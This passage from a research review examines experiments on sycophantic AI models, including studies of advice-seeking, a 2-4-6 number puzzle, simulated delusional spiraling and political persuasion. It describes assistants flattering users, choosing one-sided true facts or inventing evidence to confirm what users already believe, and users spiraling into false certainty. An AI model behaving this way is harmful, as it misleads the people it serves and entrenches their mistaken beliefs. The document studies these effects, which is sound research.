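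When asked what they want from advice, participants said they wanted understanding and recognition much more from friends and family than from an AI. Yet when others discussed a personal problem with an assistant, they rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for understanding and recognition. They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. In a further study, people who had just talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

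The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations on topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

The sycophantic group became more inclined than the neutral group to ask the AI for personal advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt about as understood by them, and showed no less intellectual humility. They also didn't rate themselves significantly higher relative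 to the average person.

After their conversations, people in the sycophantic group were more certain of their own perspective than those in the challenging group, but not significantly more certain than those in the neutral group. This result bears most directly on entrenchment, and it is what we would expect if criticism lowers certainty and approval does little to raise it. In another study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant didn't make people blame the other party to a conflict more, or consider that party's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral assistant.

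These results make it more plausible, but don't prove, that much of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the critical assistant. Neither result directly measures how right people felt about their own conduct. And if users take neutrality as tacit approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, a neutral assistant may also strengthen their views. Comparison with the group that had no assistant can't show whether a neutral assistant made users more certain, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured certainty after each conversation and that group had no conversations.

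The evidence that people like sycophantic advice is stronger. In the last study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, unlabeled, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than those who picked either alternative to say that their choice understood them best. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging version more often said that it was objective.

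This seems to conflict with Naveed and Fain's finding that extra sycophancy earned no higher ratings. But they compared sycophantic versions with an ordinary assistant, which already agrees with users a good deal, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral version had its validation removed. Naveed and Fain's participants were also discussing public policy, where feeling understood may matter less than in a conversation about a failing friendship.

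## Whether approval or one-sided evidence hardens beliefs

An assistant can make someone more confident without praising her. Suppose a user is 60 percent sure that remote work makes teams more productive, and her assistant gives her five true facts that support this. She treats each fact as 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds start at 3 to 2, or 1.5, and multiplying by 1.5 five times raises them to about 11.4, or about 92 percent confidence. But if the assistant would have found five such facts whether or not the claim was true, they are no evidence for it, and she should still be 60 percent sure. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the assistant chose the facts without regard to what she thought.

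Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, turn this argument into a general result. A user spreads her belief over several hypotheses and tells the assistant one of them, h*, picking it with a probability equal to how strongly she believes it. An impartial assistant replies with an example drawn from the true process, p(d | truth), and over many replies her beliefs settle on the hypothesis that best fits the truth. A sycophantic assistant draws its example from p(d | h*), so she sees what she would expect to see if her guess were right. She applies Bayes' rule either way, assuming that the assistant is impartial. With the sycophantic assistant, her average belief in each hypothesis h after seeing an example d is the same as before:

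E[p(h | d)] = p(h)

This average covers every guess the user might have voiced and every example she might have received. The examples appear in exactly the proportions her existing beliefs predict, so on average she learns nothing from them. A population of such users gets no closer to the truth, but any user who keeps receiving examples drawn from her own guess becomes steadily surer of it.

### A number puzzle

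Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a participant could easily guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits that guess, while 2-8-14 refutes it.

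| What the assistant showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences chosen to refute the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default assistant had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The confidence it produced was mostly misplaced, since about 94 percent of its users never found the rule. Among people shown confirming sequences, 8.4 percent discovered the rule, compared with 14.1 percent of those shown refuting sequences. Batista and Griffiths had predicted a difference, but this one wasn't statistically significant.

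Most of the difference in confidence arose because people became less sure when a sequence contradicted them. Random sequences lowered confidence by nearly 57 points, while the default assistant raised it by about 5. As in the experiments on personal advice, much of the harm may come from people not being corrected.

A fifth group talked to an assistant instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically but not told which sequences to choose. In that group 11.8 percent found the rule, twice the default rate, though with around 100 people per group the difference could be due to chance. Adding flattery did not obviously stop people from finding the rule. However, the puzzle differs greatly from political questions, because people have no strong prior opinions about 2-4-6 and the assistant supplied all the evidence that participants had.

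### Spirals built from true facts

Some users become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) call this delusional spiraling in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, and cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project. They simulated a perfectly rational person to find out whether sycophancy could cause that person to spiral.

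The simulated user starts out 50 percent sure of a claim. In each round she voices an opinion, picking each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece points towards the truth 60 percent of the time, so its strength is 1.5 to 1, as in the remote-work example. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making up evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief and voices a new opinion, which is a little more likely to match the last one.

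Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, the fraction of replies that were sycophantic, and counted how often the user reached 99 percent confidence in the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

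They then tried two remedies. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence made spirals rarer, but the rate still rose with π, because a chatbot can support a false belief by choosing among true facts. Warning the user also helped. A warned user estimates how sycophantic the chatbot is as she goes along and adjusts her trust in its replies, and she quickly detects a very sycophantic one. But she remained vulnerable to moderate sycophancy, and selected truths misled her more often than fabrications did, probably because selection is harder to detect statistically. In one of the real cases, Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, likewise came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic but kept spiraling.

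The model doesn't represent praise, liking or trust in a friendly voice. It shows that one-sided evidence is enough to produce false certainty, which supports premise 3 without relying on premise 4, but it doesn't show that approval has no effect. The simulated user also hears from nobody else for 100 rounds, whereas a real user might mention her theory to a colleague. Chandra and colleagues suggest that π is 50 to 70 percent for leading models, but they take this range from SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users push back, not how they select evidence.

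### Facts and validation tested separately

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political questions, which people usually know a good deal about and care about before they ask a chatbot. Hedrih describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot that had no special instructions, one with a chatbot told to validate their view, and one with a chatbot told to question it. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

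Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, a small degree of entrenchment. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Hedrih, in a January 2026 account of the same effects, reports that it reduced certainty as well. In the newest account, a brief summary titled *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) write more cautiously that explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable models "sometimes" shifted attitudes. It seems best not to assume that the effect appears on every topic.

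The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), is directly relevant to premise 4. Rathje and colleagues split the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who used the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme views than people who used the disagreeable one. This difference did not appear when the chatbots supplied no facts, though validation did affect how much people enjoyed the conversation.

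On this evidence, premise 4 is backwards, because the supporting facts hardened people's beliefs and the approval made the experience pleasant. But the comparison is with a disagreeable chatbot, so part of the gap may come from opposing facts moderating people's views rather than supporting facts hardening them. Also, five equal groups would have had only about 240 people each. If the whole effect of a sycophantic chatbot is under three points, the study could easily have missed a small contribution from validation alone.

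### What moves people to the other side

Facts also seem to be the main reason people change their minds. In the voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, GPT-4o moved opinions by 0.96 points on the 11-point scale when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and by 0.38 points the other way when it argued that feminism had gone too far. With no assigned stance, it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". These figures are relative to people who only recorded their own views.

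GPT-4o enthusiastically agreed with users or praised them in at least 94 percent of conversations in every group, so validation can't explain why one stance persuaded so much better than the other. Its use of evidence varied more. It brought in outside facts or examples in 98 percent of conversations when arguing "not far enough", 88 percent when arguing "too far" and 73 percent when it had no stance. Beliefs shifted most in the group where it used evidence most often, but the other two groups shifted by about the same amount despite the 15-point difference between them.

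Sycophancy was associated with a stronger feeling that the assistant was on the user's side (b = 2.65, p < .001), but not with opinion change (b = −0.05, p = .839). The second result is weak because the researchers didn't control which conversations were sycophantic. Sycophancy also appeared in 87 to 98 percent of conversations, depending on the group, which left only about 40 of the 452 without it for comparison.

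The coefficient for opinion change is also a poor measure of entrenchment, because it measures whether sycophantic conversations moved everyone in the same direction, and moves towards opposite extremes would cancel out. A better test is whether the effect of sycophancy depended on people's starting opinions. That interaction was not significant (b = −0.13, p = .154), and its negative sign points towards milder opinions, not more extreme ones. But this test relies on the same 40 or so conversations.

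*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) offers better evidence that facts change people's minds. In its much larger experiments, AI persuaded people more when it made more factual claims in a conversation.

### Sycophantic advice that made choices less extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann found nearly the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. They gave each of about 1,500 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest savings, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after chatting for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

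The outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned up (towards sharing more, say) and people who had leaned down:

change in polarization = (effect of the chat on those leaning up) − (effect on those leaning down)

The chat with AI brought the two groups closer together. Its effects on them were −0.113 and +0.103 standard deviations, so the gap shrank by 0.216. Without AI the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations, so a few minutes of conversation closed about a fifth of it. Only one of the 30 decisions, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed signs of the gap widening.

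This happened even though the assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning, and it tended to flatter people in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann had described the set-up to 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people further apart.

For some conversations, Conlon and Schwardmann also instructed the AI to help users feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77 percent, and the moderating effect shrank to −0.033, which is not significantly different from zero. More sycophancy therefore did push people towards their initial leanings, but only enough to cancel the benefit of the advice.

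Their explanation is that useful information outweighs sycophancy. Someone who leans towards sharing her money has probably already thought of the reasons to share it, so the 38 percent of considerations on the other side are more likely to be new to her and therefore count for more. They also suggest that people may discount an assistant's habitual agreeableness, much as buyers discount an advertisement, and that a little validation may make people more willing to learn. On tasks with a correct answer, the default assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which independently supports the idea that people learned something useful.

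The data fit other explanations less well. If people had recoiled from obvious flattery, the more sycophantic assistant would have moderated their choices more, but it moderated them less. If the chat had worked only by giving people more time to think, tasks that took longer would have shown larger effects, but they didn't. Across conversations, the share of supporting considerations best predicted the effect on choices, and flattery predicted it worst. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, although this study didn't vary flattery and content separately.

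The default assistant made people more certain that they had chosen well, which is reasonable if their choices had improved. The more sycophantic version made them even more certain but reduced errors by less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. Measuring only people's choices would miss this added certainty, which is much closer to what the critics fear.

### Instructed flattery and default assistants

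Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made opinions more extreme, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic assistant made choices less extreme. Much of this conflict disappears when we compare similar chatbots, because the ones that hardened opinions had instructions to validate people. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to what Rathje and colleagues had predicted. Naveed and Fain also found that an assistant's level of sycophancy did not affect how often people changed their opinions. So there is little evidence that ordinary assistants make political opinions more extreme in a single session.

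Instructions can't fully explain the difference, because Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant also had them and still didn't make choices more extreme than no chat did. The subject matter probably explains some of the rest. Few people tie their identity to how they split a budget between two goods, but many tie it to their views on abortion or gun control. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions like these. People may also have heard the opposing arguments on abortion many times already, so an assistant that mentions them would tell them nothing new.

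The default assistant did raise confidence in the number puzzle, but people there depended entirely on it for evidence, and a sequence that fits a wrong guess gives no hint that the guess is wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, by contrast, more than a third of the considerations went against the user's leaning. How much contrary evidence users still see may matter more than how sycophantic the assistant sounds.

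### Approval as a reason to come back

Critics could still argue that approval hardens beliefs indirectly, even if every change in belief comes from one-sided facts. People may enjoy being validated and come back for more conversations, each of which gives them more of those facts. Experiments that assign people to an assistant for one short conversation would miss this effect, because participants don't choose which assistant to use or whether to return.

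There is decent evidence for each separate link. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased, so they had little reason to discount the facts those chatbots gave them. Cheng and colleagues found that people whose assistant had taken their side trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

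But these studies compared sycophantic assistants with disagreeable or critical ones. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with a default one, and people rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference was only marginally significant. People who used AI at least weekly did not seem more vulnerable, since the default assistant moderated their choices more than it did those of less frequent users.

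The indirect route also depends on how one-sided the assistant is. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and every one raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About two thirds of them were less sycophantic than the experiment's default assistant, which had already moderated people's choices. A user who regularly asks an assistant like that about everyday decisions will keep hearing objections she hadn't thought of, though she may already have heard all the objections it raises about gun control.
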